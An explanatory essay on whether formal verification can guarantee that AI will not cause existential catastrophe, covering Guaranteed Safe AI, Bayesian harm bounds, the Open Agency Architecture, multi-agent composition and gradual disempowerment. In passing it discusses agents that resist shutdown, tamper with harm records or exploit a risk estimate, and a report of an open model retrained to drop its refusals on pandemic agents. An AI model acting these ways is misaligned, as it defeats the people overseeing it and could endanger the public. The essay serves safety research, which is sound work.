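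Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over the laborious work of writing verified code and finding proofs, and AI systems have since become very good at finding machine-checkable proofs. This makes the verifier easier to build but helps much less with the specification. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro put off the question of how to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct" in favour of easier targets such as secure logins and cryptocurrency networks.

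### Models that are loose but sound

A proof can still hold when the model is imprecise, as long as the model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, which can be accurate even though it doesn't give the exact temperature.

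Suppose an AI controller runs a machine that starts at 30°C and must never exceed 50°C. At full power the machine actually warms by about 3 degrees an hour, but the engineers aren't sure of the rate, so they model it as anywhere between 2 and 5 degrees an hour. Under this model, the temperature after four hours is between 38°C and 50°C, so the verifier can prove that four hours at full power are safe. It can't approve a fifth hour, because the temperature could then reach 55°C under the model. The machine actually reaches only about 42°C after four hours and would reach about 45°C after five, so the proof is correct but the four-hour limit is stricter than necessary.

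A model that used only the best estimate, 3 degrees an hour, would have allowed six hours at full power. On a hot day with 4 degrees of warming an hour, the machine would have reached 54°C. A range of 0 to 20 degrees an hour would be safer than 2 to 5 but would allow only one hour. If a broken fan could cause 6 degrees of warming an hour, the 2-to-5 model was never sound, and the four hours it "proved" safe could end at 54°C. The engineers therefore need a range that includes the true rate but is narrow enough for the machine to be useful.

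Useful models often have no certified limit on their error. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the robot was good enough to beat most human players, even though the simplification has no certified limit on its error.

Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases where nobody can justify any single probability. The framework handles these cases by letting the world model return a set of probability distributions instead of one. The verifier must then prove the property for every distribution in the set.

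Dalrymple and colleagues suggest assuming the worst case for human behaviour, because an interpretable and highly accurate model of people may not be possible. For example, if an AI system recommends evacuating a town, the chance of a fatal accident might be 0.1% if most residents obey, 0.4% if half obey, and 3% if they panic. With trustworthy probabilities for the three reactions, one could average these figures. Without them, the only upper limit certain to hold is 3%, so a verifier that allows at most 1% would reject the recommendation.

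The method avoids made-up probabilities, but somebody still has to decide what goes into the set. If the model allows people to do anything, in some cases they react disastrously to every possible output, so no output passes. Leaving out the most extreme reactions makes the system useful again, but each omission is an assumption that could be wrong.

### When the model may be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest folding the model's unreliability into the guarantee. Suppose that a policy provably meets its specification in the world model over n steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. The policy should then stay safe in reality with probability at least

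(1 − e)ⁿ.

The model has a chance of at least 1 − e of being right on the first step, and the same chance on each later step if it was right on all the earlier ones. Multiplying these chances over n steps gives a chance of at least (1 − e)^n of being right throughout. If the limit of e applied only to each step taken separately, errors on different steps might never occur in the same run, and the guarantee would weaken slightly, to 1 − ne.

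The chance of an error adds up over many steps. Suppose a step is one day and e is 0.0001, so that the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong on any given day. Over ten years, or about 3,650 days, even a perfect proof gives only 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 69%, assurance of safety. The true probability of safety may be much higher, since most modelling errors are harmless, but the proof doesn't establish that. For 99% assurance, e has to be about 0.0000027, or roughly one error in a thousand years.

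The formula doesn't supply the error rate e, which is too small to measure in practice. It would take around 3,000 years of observation without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. Running 3,000 copies of the system for one year would produce the same amount of data, but the copies would share their model's blind spots and would all be running in the same unusual year. In practice, e would have to come from expert judgement or another model, so the guarantee would include an estimate, however rigorous the rest of it is.

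Designers can reduce the problem by catching errors before they do damage. A runtime monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. In the ten-year example, the monitor would have to catch more than 97% of model errors in time to raise the assurance from 69% to 99%. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a related design in which the verifier proves only that, over the next couple of steps, the system will stay in a condition from which a cautious backup controller could recover. The verifier doesn't have to prove that an advanced controller is safe for years ahead.

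This is a sensible way to avoid long-range predictions, and it suits machines that have a safe state to return to. But it relies on recovery being possible. If a step releases a self-spreading pathogen, no backup controller can undo it, so the model must correctly predict that step's effects.

### Letting the most cautious plausible theory decide

A system could learn a world model from data and track its uncertainty, rather than assume a good model from the start. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out what could be proved about such a system. They picture a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the correct member may be outvoted, but if it always adopts the highest estimate of the danger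 given by any member, its estimate can never be lower than the correct one.

Real theories aren't all equally plausible, so the method weights them. Each theory starts with a prior, which is its plausibility before any data. Bayes' rule then raises the plausibility of theories that predicted the data well and lowers that of the others. The result is called the posterior. Take four theories about a proposed action, with invented numbers:

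| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm if the theory is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| C | 9% | 4% | 0.36% |
| D | 1% | 50% | 0.50% |

The products add up to an average prediction of 0.98%. A safeguard that used this average and tolerated a 2% risk would allow the action, even though the chance of disaster could be about 50%.

The first of the paper's two main bounds picks the theory with the largest product, in this case D, and uses its prediction of 50%. In the proof, P is a theory's posterior and h is its probability of harm, with a star for the true theory and a tilde for the chosen one. The chosen theory has the largest product, so P̃h̃ ≥ P\*h\*. With enough data the true theory becomes the most plausible, so P\* ≥ P̃. Therefore h̃ ≥ h\*, meaning the chosen theory gives harm at least as high a probability as the true theory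 does. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and it assumes that the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source, an assumption Bengio and colleagues call unrealistic.

Their second bound does not need that assumption. It ranks the theories by posterior, keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it, and takes the most pessimistic prediction among those. With α at 5%, it keeps theory C, whose 9 is about 9% of the 99 that C and the theories above it hold together, but excludes D, which has only 1% of the total. The bound is then 4%.

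The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this figure is never below the true probability of harm, at any time and for any action, provided that

α < δ × (prior of the true theory).

The condition comes from a fact about Bayes' rule. Unlucky data can make the true theory look less plausible, but the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. For example, if the true theory starts at 20%, it has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever dropping below 2%.

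The true theory must therefore be among the hypotheses from the start. If its prior is zero, Bayes' rule keeps its probability at zero however much data arrives. Bengio and colleagues point out that the learner will then settle on whichever theories come closest to the truth in predicting the observations. The bound on harm may still not hold, because the theory that best predicts ordinary events can be wrong about a rare disaster.

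The true theory also needs a large enough prior. Suppose the system considers so many theories that the true one starts at one in a million, and the designers want 99% confidence. Then α must be below 0.00000001, so the system has to take extremely implausible theories into account, and D, with its 50%, is back in the set. Considering more theories makes it more likely that the true one is among them, but it also makes the system more cautious. Since nobody knows which theory is true, nobody can look up its prior to check whether α is small enough.

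Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, for up to 25 turns, and the game "exploded" if a reward went above a threshold. Over 10,000 games, a safeguard with α close to 0 prevented most explosions but rejected nearly every action. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. Middling values did about as well as the simple average. Even a safeguard given the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per turn, because 25 turns at that risk carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The bound covers one action at a time, so risks accumulate over the game, as the model errors did in the previous calculation.

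The system can also learn the wrong definition of harm from its data. One theory might count an event as harm when people are hurt, and another when the records show that somebody was hurt. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish the two theories. With a small enough α, both stay in the set, so the system can avoid tampering with the records if the first theory treats tampering as harmful. Bengio and colleagues leave several other problems open, including how to compute the posteriors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

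### Predictors without goals

Bengio's group has since moved towards AI that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to explain and predict. It argues that an AI is a dangerous agent only if it combines intelligence with goals and means of acting on the world. The Scientist AI would have no goals and few means of acting, though the paper acknowledges that agent-like behaviour could still emerge in subtle ways.

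*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) made the safety argument more formal. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that develops AI meant to be safe by design, announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as the work of a team led by Bengio. The paper's theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a defined harmful event with more than a set probability even with a safeguard in place.

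Two ideas support the bound. The first is that the harm in question can't come about by chance, because it would take many coordinated errors, and very few possible predictors make exactly those errors. The second is that training doesn't push towards those predictors, because it never rewards a prediction for its consequences in the world. An honest predictor can therefore forecast that a person would lie without giving a deceptive answer itself.

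To see how strong the first idea could be, suppose a disaster required 100 wrong answers, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance of occurring. The probability of all 100 would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But if a single flaw in the training data could cause all of them, the probability could be as high as that of the flaw. The theorem's conditions therefore matter more than the size of the number. The result also leaves out harms that need only one or two mistakes, and it covers only the predictor. The predictor could still give an honest and correct answer to someone who wants to build a weapon, which the safeguard would have to prevent.

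Bengio told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics could be used to train an agent that keeps these guarantees. That would matter because many customers want AI systems that carry out tasks, and a safe predictor doesn't protect anyone from the agents that other companies sell.

### Traps that a learner can't safely discover

All of these methods depend on knowing which actions are catastrophic. Learning systems usually find out what actions do by trying them. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that this can't work in general if some mistakes are irreversible.

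"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" concerns agents that learn from rewards and are guaranteed eventually to act as well as possible from their current situation, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The paper proves that, if the real environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become something the agent can no longer bring about. When the event is the agent's own destruction, this means that the agent ends up either destroyed or too limited to destroy itself.

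The proof depends on the agent having to try everything. Suppose it stops trying some action after the hundredth attempt. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward forever after a 101st attempt. An agent that must do well in every environment can't ignore this one, so it tries again, and the same argument applies after every later attempt. If each attempt has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing disaster, the chance of getting through 10,000 attempts without one is below 0.005%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

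The theorem covers any event that can be defined in terms of what the agent does and observes, and human extinction could be one. An agent powerful enough to cause it, and built to explore this thoroughly, would at some point either cause it or lose the power to. This is an argument against one way of building agents, and it doesn't rule out safe AI. An agent that weighs the plausibility of each possible environment may decide that further experiments aren't worthwhile and stop, though it may then never discover the best course of action.

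Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and needs the mentor less and less. The mentor must be trustworthy and won't always recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, although an ordinary person may avoid many such sequences simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) instead proposes an agent that becomes pessimistic in unfamiliar circumstances. When there are strong signs of "unknown unknowns", the agent gives more weight to the possibility that its experience no longer applies and that large losses lie ahead. The paper proves that if these signs are strong enough, the agent's reward-seeking part doesn't act. However, no algorithm can always determine whether they are strong enough, so a real system could only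 approximate this test.

The trap theorem also exposes a limit of the Bayesian bound. Suppose two theories make the same predictions about everything anyone has observed and differ only about an action nobody has tried. One predicts that the action is harmless and the other that it ends civilisation. If the first theory starts out a thousand times more plausible, it will stay that way, because no safe observation favours either. A cautious system will either forbid the action indefinitely or allow it based on that original ratio. Indirect evidence, for example from small-scale experiments or well-understood physics, can help if it bears on the disagreement. Without such evidence, the bound on the worst outcomes depends on the priors somebody chose at the start.

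## Whether the model could cover a whole civilisation

A proof that AI will not end civilisation needs a model of civilisation, or at least of every part through which disaster could come, just as a proof about an AI that runs a machine needs a model of the machine. The most ambitious plan for building such a model is the Open Agency Architecture, set out in 2022 and 2023 by David Dalrymple, who was also one of two lead authors on the guaranteed safe AI framework.

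### The Open Agency Architecture

The goal is an AI system that can end the period in which somebody's dangerous AI might cause a catastrophe, without causing one itself. The fullest account comes from Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple, known online as davidad, proofread. The plan has four stages:

1. AI systems close to human level write a formal model of the world, drawing on about two million scientific papers, and people check it line by line. Other AI systems help people write down what they want to avoid and achieve.
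2. A learning system practises inside the model and produces several policies. A verifier proves limits on how likely each policy is to break the rules, and a formal bargaining procedure picks one.
3. Researchers examine the chosen policy with ordinary safety methods, such as deliberately trying to make it misbehave.
4. The policy goes to work in the real world for a limited time, perhaps a week. It trains narrower agents for tasks that last perhaps a minute. If the results are bad, people delete it and repeat the earlier stages.

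The model would work at several scales. If a robot is tidying a room, the model can leave out molecules, but if somebody is running a chemistry experiment there, it has to include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion. Where scientific theories conflict, the model includes all of them, and a policy has to pass under the least favourable one.

Kolly and Segerie identify four hypotheses behind the plan: science is enough to build the model, coarse prohibitions are enough to ensure safety, the checking is feasible, and designers can limit an AI's planning to a fixed period.

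### Whether science suffices for the model

Dalrymple thought the model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. It could leave a lot out. For example, it wouldn't need advanced particle physics, because the verifier could reject any policy that might interfere with experiments at CERN. But Kolly and Segerie admit nobody knows how much of the biosphere and human society it would have to include.

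People would also have to understand the model to check it. The plan relies on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning with sets of probability distributions. Kolly and Segerie report that Vanessa Kosoy, one of its developers, said only three people in the world fully understood it. Better software could hide some of the difficulty from the experts who check individual parts.

A small demonstration would help, and the plan's early roadmap included a toy version based on the video game Super Mario. About two years later, one of the guide's authors wrote in a review that nobody had published one and that the lack of prototypes was his main concern. Another reviewer doubted that the approach could produce even a provably safe robot factory, a much easier target than a civilisation.

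Andrew Dickson published a critique of such proposals in 2024. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI framework, replied in 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Three of Dickson's objections concern the world model.

Dickson's most basic objection is that a proof covers only a model of the world. He points to the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its software would run as designed, but they hadn't proved that the lander would land, or that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. Ammann replies that an inexact model can still support a correct proof if it is a sound over-approximation. She adds that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. Both points are right, but somebody still has to show that the model leaves out nothing important.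 Engineers can often do this for a motor or a battery, but it is much less clear how anyone would do it for a society.

Dickson also argues that the worst threats are too complex to model. To find out whether a new virus is dangerous, he says, one would have to simulate an entire human body. Ammann answers that one can prove something simpler. A virus has to get into human cells to infect anyone, so a verifier could pair each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the pair would let the virus in. Each calculation covers a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

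This is a good reply because it replaces an impossible prediction with a much smaller one. If a virus encodes 30 proteins and human cells have 3,000 relevant surface proteins, the verifier has to check 90,000 pairs, which is a lot of work but doesn't require simulating bodies. The method works because infection has to pass through a known bottleneck. It wouldn't detect a virus that destroys crops, and nobody knows of a similar bottleneck that every threat to civilisation must pass through.

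Dickson's third objection is that a model needs detailed data about the starting state of the world, which nobody has. Ammann replies that only exact predictions need complete data, and that it is often enough to know that some quantity will stay below a limit. This works when small errors stay small. If an error doubles every week, an uncertainty of 1 unit grows to 1,024 units in ten weeks, and the limit soon becomes useless. Ammann accepts that the approach suits domains that are well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics.

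She also says that it is a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out. The operator of an electricity grid, for example, can predict total demand without knowing who will boil a kettle. Existential risk is a poor fit because the outcome could depend on one head of state or a few people in a laboratory. Ammann and Dickson therefore disagree less about modelling a whole civilisation than it first appears.

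Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general reason for optimism: a dangerous AI would itself need a world it could model, so a verifier might be able to model that world too. This inference is weaker than it looks. A verifier has to cover every route to disaster, and people have to understand its model, whereas the AI's knowledge might be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read. An AI can also correct its plan as events unfold, while a proof has to cover the possibilities in advance. Some catastrophes, such as gradual disempowerment, can also happen without a plan.

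### Prohibitions, proofs and time limits

The second hypothesis, deontic sufficiency, is that a list of coarse prohibitions would be enough to prevent catastrophe. *Safety First*, a short explanation of the idea, describes it as separating the goal of avoiding terrible outcomes from that of getting everything people want. Dalrymple's analogy is that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect people's hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels.

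Many of the prohibitions would protect boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. The mathematical version of a boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all influence between an inside and an outside. Violence and infection cross a person's boundary, so the rules could forbid an AI from causing them. Cancer starts inside it, so the rules probably wouldn't let the AI cure cancer.

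In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a 2024 dialogue, Dalrymple agrees that protecting boundaries isn't sufficient for safety, and that things like clean air and water may need rules of their own. He also notes that a naive rule would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour even if the patient had consented. An exception for consent would solve that problem, but people could then consent to every step of handing control to AI systems and still end up permanently disempowered.

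A commenter in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* thinks that no finite list of prohibitions would ensure existential safety. Nobody has proved this, but the 80-decibel rule works because people know how loud noise damages ears, and there is no comparable knowledge of all the ways a civilisation can fail. Dalrymple hoped only for rules that would hold for a few weeks, until something better replaced them, but Kolly and Segerie worry that people might end up relying on them for decades.

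The third hypothesis is that a verifier could prove the required limits. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022, though they could verify agents only in simple environments. AI systems have since made proofs much easier to find. One promising technique is to look for a certificate compact enough to check quickly. For example, a ball rolling in a bowl with friction never gains energy, so it can't climb out if it starts with too little energy to reach the rim. Checking that its energy never increases replaces simulating every possible path. Engineers can train neural networks to find similar quantities for complicated machines, but it is hard to think of one for a society.

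The fourth hypothesis is that designers can make an AI plan only for a fixed period. One method is to impose a large penalty if it is still running at the deadline. Suppose a task earns between 0 and 10 points and the penalty is 1,000. An agent that is certain to stop on time scores at least 0. An agent with a probability q of still running scores at most

10 − 1,000q,

which is below 0 if q is more than 1%. If stopping for certain is possible, the best policy therefore has at most a 1% chance of running over. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, study a related idea, which is to train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they don't resist shutdown.

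The penalty works only if training produces an agent that maximises this reward. It also limits how long the agent runs, but not how long its effects last. An agent could release a pathogen and then shut down on schedule, and the verifier would still have to predict what happened afterwards.

### Why "humanity survives" can't be proved

Suppose all of this worked, except that nobody could predict individual people. The framework would then require the proof to hold for everything people might do. That includes causing human extinction, so no proof could show that humanity survives.

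Let π be the AI's policy and h a full description of how people behave. An absolute guarantee would say that

P(catastrophe | π, h) ≤ p for every h.

If people are free to do anything, they can start a nuclear war or release an engineered virus. Some h therefore leads to catastrophe whatever the AI does, even if it does nothing. For that h the probability of catastrophe is 1, so the inequality holds only if p is 1.

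The designers have two options. They could give the AI enough power to block every destructive choice that people might make, but an AI with that much power over people would come close to the permanent loss of control that the guarantee was supposed to prevent. Or they could restrict what people can do in the model, but then the guarantee would depend on an assumption about human behaviour.

A toy model shows what the second option achieves. Suppose that human action alone causes a catastrophe with a yearly probability somewhere between 0 and 1%, and nobody knows where in that range it lies. One AI system adds at most one in a million per year. The probability of catastrophe in a given year is then at most 1.0001%. Over a century, the results are:

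| Yearly risk from people | Risk over 100 years, AI idle | Risk over 100 years, AI running | Most the AI can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.0100% | 0.0100 points |
| 0.5% | 39.4230% | 39.4290% | 0.0061 points |
| 1% | 63.3968% | 63.4005% | 0.0037 points |

The best absolute bound on the risk is about 63.4%, which is too high to be reassuring. Making the AI perfectly safe would barely change it, because nearly all of the 63.4% comes from people. Comparing the risk with and without the AI is much more informative, because the AI adds at most 0.01 percentage points in a century, whatever the human risk is.

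### Comparing the AI with doing nothing

Researchers have adopted specifications of this comparative kind. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) set out a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). One of his examples is an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. After the programme changed course, its 2026 thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, likewise described limits on harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual".

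Comparing the risk with and without the AI still addresses the question, because whether AI *causes* a catastrophe depends on what would have happened without it. But the comparison has to be made separately for each possible state of the world. In the toy model, the worst-case risk is about 1% a year with or without the AI. A verifier that compared only those two worst cases would miss an AI that raised the true risk from 0 to 1%. Dalrymple's version avoids this by holding the unknowns fixed when making the comparison.

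Human behaviour is one of the unknowns, and the AI may change it, but the table assumes that people pose the same risk whether the AI is running or idle. If people can instead respond to the AI in any way that keeps their yearly risk between 0 and 1%, they might pose no risk while it is idle and a 1% risk once it is running. The most the AI could add to the yearly risk then rises from one in a million to just over 1%, about ten thousand times as much. Over a century that comes to 63.4 percentage points, so the comparison is now as weak as the absolute bound.

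A guarantee covering a whole civilisation also needs a limit on how far the AI can shift human behaviour. If the AI can raise the yearly risk from people by at most 0.1 percentage points, it can add at most about 9.5 points over a century. Almost all of that comes from the assumed limit on people's reactions, and almost none from the one-in-a-million bound that the engineers proved. The limit on reactions would have to come from evidence about societies.

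For example, a government with an excellent AI adviser may become more willing to start a war it expects to win. The problem is especially awkward for the Open Agency Architecture, because an AI that ends the period of danger has to change what people do, for instance by making it harder for them to build dangerous AI. The plan's main benefit therefore depends on changing people's behaviour, which is the kind of effect the comparison handles worst.

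What "doing nothing" means also changes over time. Suppose an AI runs a country's electricity grid for ten years, and by then no staff remain who could run it by hand. If the AI stopped, the blackout would kill thousands of people. Almost any policy would look safe by comparison, including some that would have failed the test in the first year. The designers could instead compare the AI with a world that never adopted it, but then the model would have to describe how those ten years would have gone without the AI.

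These difficulties matter less for narrow uses. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple looked for applications that were predictable in principle, such as balancing an electricity grid. For subjects like epidemiology and the economy, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof of consistency can show that the parts of a model fit together, but not that it matches reality.

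### Who decides, and what the specification leaves out

Somebody has to choose the prohibitions, the acceptable level of risk and the baseline. In the Open Agency Architecture, stakeholders bargain over these choices. Kolly and Segerie point out that the plan leaves open whether the parties are countries, religions, companies or generations, who speaks for them, how much weight each gets, and how to measure their gains and losses.

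The choice of parties can decide the result. One standard bargaining rule, due to the mathematician John Nash, picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains. Suppose plan A gives one party a gain of 6 and the other a gain of 2, while plan B gives each a gain of 4. The products are 12 and 16, so B wins. If the first party is a bloc of two countries, and they bargain separately with the same gains each as the bloc had, the products become 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so A wins. A verifier could prove that an AI follows either plan, but it couldn't determine how many parties there should be.

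ARIA's programme treats this as a problem for social science. Ammann hopes for specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". The aim is sensible, but people would have to judge whether a specification met it, and they might disagree.

Loss of potential is the hardest outcome to define and the hardest to include in the model. A verifier can check a week-long plan for deaths or broken boundaries, because those are events within the model, but it can't check whether the plan would prevent a much better future. Comparing the AI with doing nothing doesn't help, because someone would then also have to value all the futures without the AI. Deontic sufficiency leaves this problem out by design. A rule that stops an AI from curing cancer might even reduce humanity's potential.

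A specification could instead require something people can check on a set date, for example that an elected body can still switch off any AI system within a month. That is much easier to state formally, but it protects only one means of recovery, which is of little use once people can no longer live without their AI systems.

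## Extending a guarantee to every developer and over centuries

Even if somebody overcame the modelling problems and proved that one developer's AI systems were very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, humanity's survival would still depend on every other developer avoiding one, and on nothing going wrong in any later year.

### Adding up the developers

The simplest way to combine guarantees from several developers is to add up their risk bounds, as with separate bounds for extinction, disempowerment and loss of potential. This rule, called the union bound, holds even if the failures aren't independent. If twenty developers have each proved that their systems carry at most a 0.1% risk of causing an existential catastrophe this century, their combined risk is at most 20 × 0.1%, or 2%.

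Suppose another developer has proved nothing and its systems carry a 5% risk, which is more than the other twenty combined. The total risk is then between 5% and 7%. If the certified developers improved their proofs a hundredfold, the upper limit would fall only to 5.02%, but if the last developer met the original standard, it would fall to 2.1%. In practice, nobody would know that the uncertified risk was 5%, so nobody could prove a useful limit on the total.

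Doubts about the proofs' assumptions add up too. If all twenty certified developers rely on one world model, and it has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, the limit for the group rises from 2% to 3%. If each relies on its own model, with the same 1% chance of error, the limit rises to 22%. Sharing one carefully checked model gives a lower limit, but if that model is badly wrong, all twenty guarantees fail at once.

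The union bound also counts only catastrophes that a single developer's systems cause. If two developers' systems cause a disaster by interacting, it may not count toward either developer's 0.1%.

### Proving that safe parts stay safe together

Engineers use a method called assume-guarantee reasoning to check systems whose parts interact. Capucci and Myers (2026) explain in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* that each part comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour while that assumption holds. To combine the parts, an engineer checks that their guarantees satisfy one another's assumptions and together imply the requirement for the whole system. This can be far easier than checking the whole system at once.

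Suppose two AI systems run neighbouring electricity grids. Each guarantees that it won't draw more than 100 megawatts from the other in the next minute, provided the other has stayed within that limit so far. Both start at zero, so both keep to the limit in the first minute. That meets the condition of each guarantee for the second minute, so both keep to the limit again, and so on for ever. This reasoning is sound despite looking circular, because each guarantee depends only on what has already happened.

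The computer scientists Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport point out in *Conjoining Specifications* that a contract of the form "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds" is too weak. One grid could break its promise on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and the first would still have kept to its contract, because its assumption that the other would keep its promise was false over the week as a whole. They instead require each guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption does.

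Promises that something will *eventually* happen are harder to combine. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) describes Alice and Bob, who each promise to act after the other has acted. Both can wait forever without breaking their promises. Two AI companies that each promise to pause once the other has paused are in the same position.

The method fails if any party breaks its contract. Abadi and Lamport (1994) observe in *Open Systems in TLA* that no system behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. If a third grid starts drawing 500 megawatts, the first two systems' assumptions are false and their proofs no longer guarantee anything. The environment of a widely used AI system includes uncertified systems and billions of people, and no proof guarantees how any of them will behave.

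Harm is also possible when everyone keeps their promises. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together even if neither could reach it alone. For example, one AI system might be able to design a dangerous DNA sequence and another to order the DNA, though neither could do both. The proof needs only three capabilities and a rule that the first two together produce the third. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. Combining capabilities is common in ordinary use. Of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed two or more earlier results at once.

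Spera's theorem rules out certifying each agent as safe on its own and assuming that the group is then safe. Spera's conclusion that better components can't solve the problem is too strong, because a stricter contract, under which no agent may design dangerous sequences at all, would still hold when agents work together. Another option is to check the agents' pooled capabilities, for which Spera gives a fast algorithm. But both solutions need a complete list of the dangerous combinations, and nobody has one for a civilisation.

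Groups of language models can also behave badly in ways that are hard to specify in a contract. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing the order of a group's members could dramatically change its output, and that early judgements spread through the group whether or not they were correct. Testing a single model wouldn't reveal these group failures, though they aren't catastrophic.

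### Losing control without a malfunction

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that small, steady improvements in AI could permanently disempower humanity, even without a technical failure. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems take over those roles, institutions lose a practical reason to look after people. The changes may also reinforce one another. For example, the owners of automated companies could use their wealth to influence politics, and new laws could then speed up automation.

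Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income, and regulators forbid any company from deploying an AI system that would cut that share by more than 0.1 percentage points. A thousand companies each deploy a system that cuts it by 0.05 points. Every system complies with the rule, but together they reduce wages to 10% of income. Regulators could limit the total cut instead, but then no developer could prove compliance alone, because whether its system is acceptable would depend on what all the other developers had deployed.

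In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one co-author said that people might fail to solve collective problems even if each person had an AI representative fully aligned with them, though he wasn't certain. He thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. For example, if several small states are in an arms race and each has a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it. Or they might compete to make threats they can't take back, and the race would continue.

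Critics doubt that people would let this happen. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment* asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by campaigning against projects that served AI systems while people starved. Jedlička (2026) makes this objection most fully in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out the protest, organised opposition and open conflict that new technologies have often provoked. People also react to what they believe is coming. A bank can collapse because its customers expect it to, and a society might turn against AI long before it has lost control.

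This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that delegating decisions isn't enough for permanent disempowerment if people keep the right to decide, have something to replace the AI systems with, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. But a guarantee against disempowerment would require proof that the opposition would form in time and win. Jedlička himself thinks that some of the most serious disruption may come from how society reacts to the expectation of advanced AI, so including those reactions in the model adds possible outcomes and makes a proof harder.

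### Dangerous knowledge

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger from artificial superintelligence (ASI) is that it would speed up science, and some discoveries could be disastrous in human hands. He thinks the usual focus on AI escaping human control misses this. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one yet, but one candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them, and several of the researchers who had been working towards them publicly stopped.

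AI systems that refuse dangerous requests help only while everyone uses such systems. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model so that it gave much more help with pandemic agents. Nielsen also thinks refusals are inherently unstable. Understanding reality is a clear goal that many people want AI to pursue, but people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to share. Armies and open-source groups will therefore draw the line in different places.

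The risk depends heavily on how many people have access. If one person in ten million would use a recipe for ruin, about 800 people worldwide would do so. Today most of them lack the skill, but a superintelligence could supply it. One such group, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, recruited more than 10,000 members, tried to bring about an apocalypse, and attacked people with sarin gas in the 1990s.

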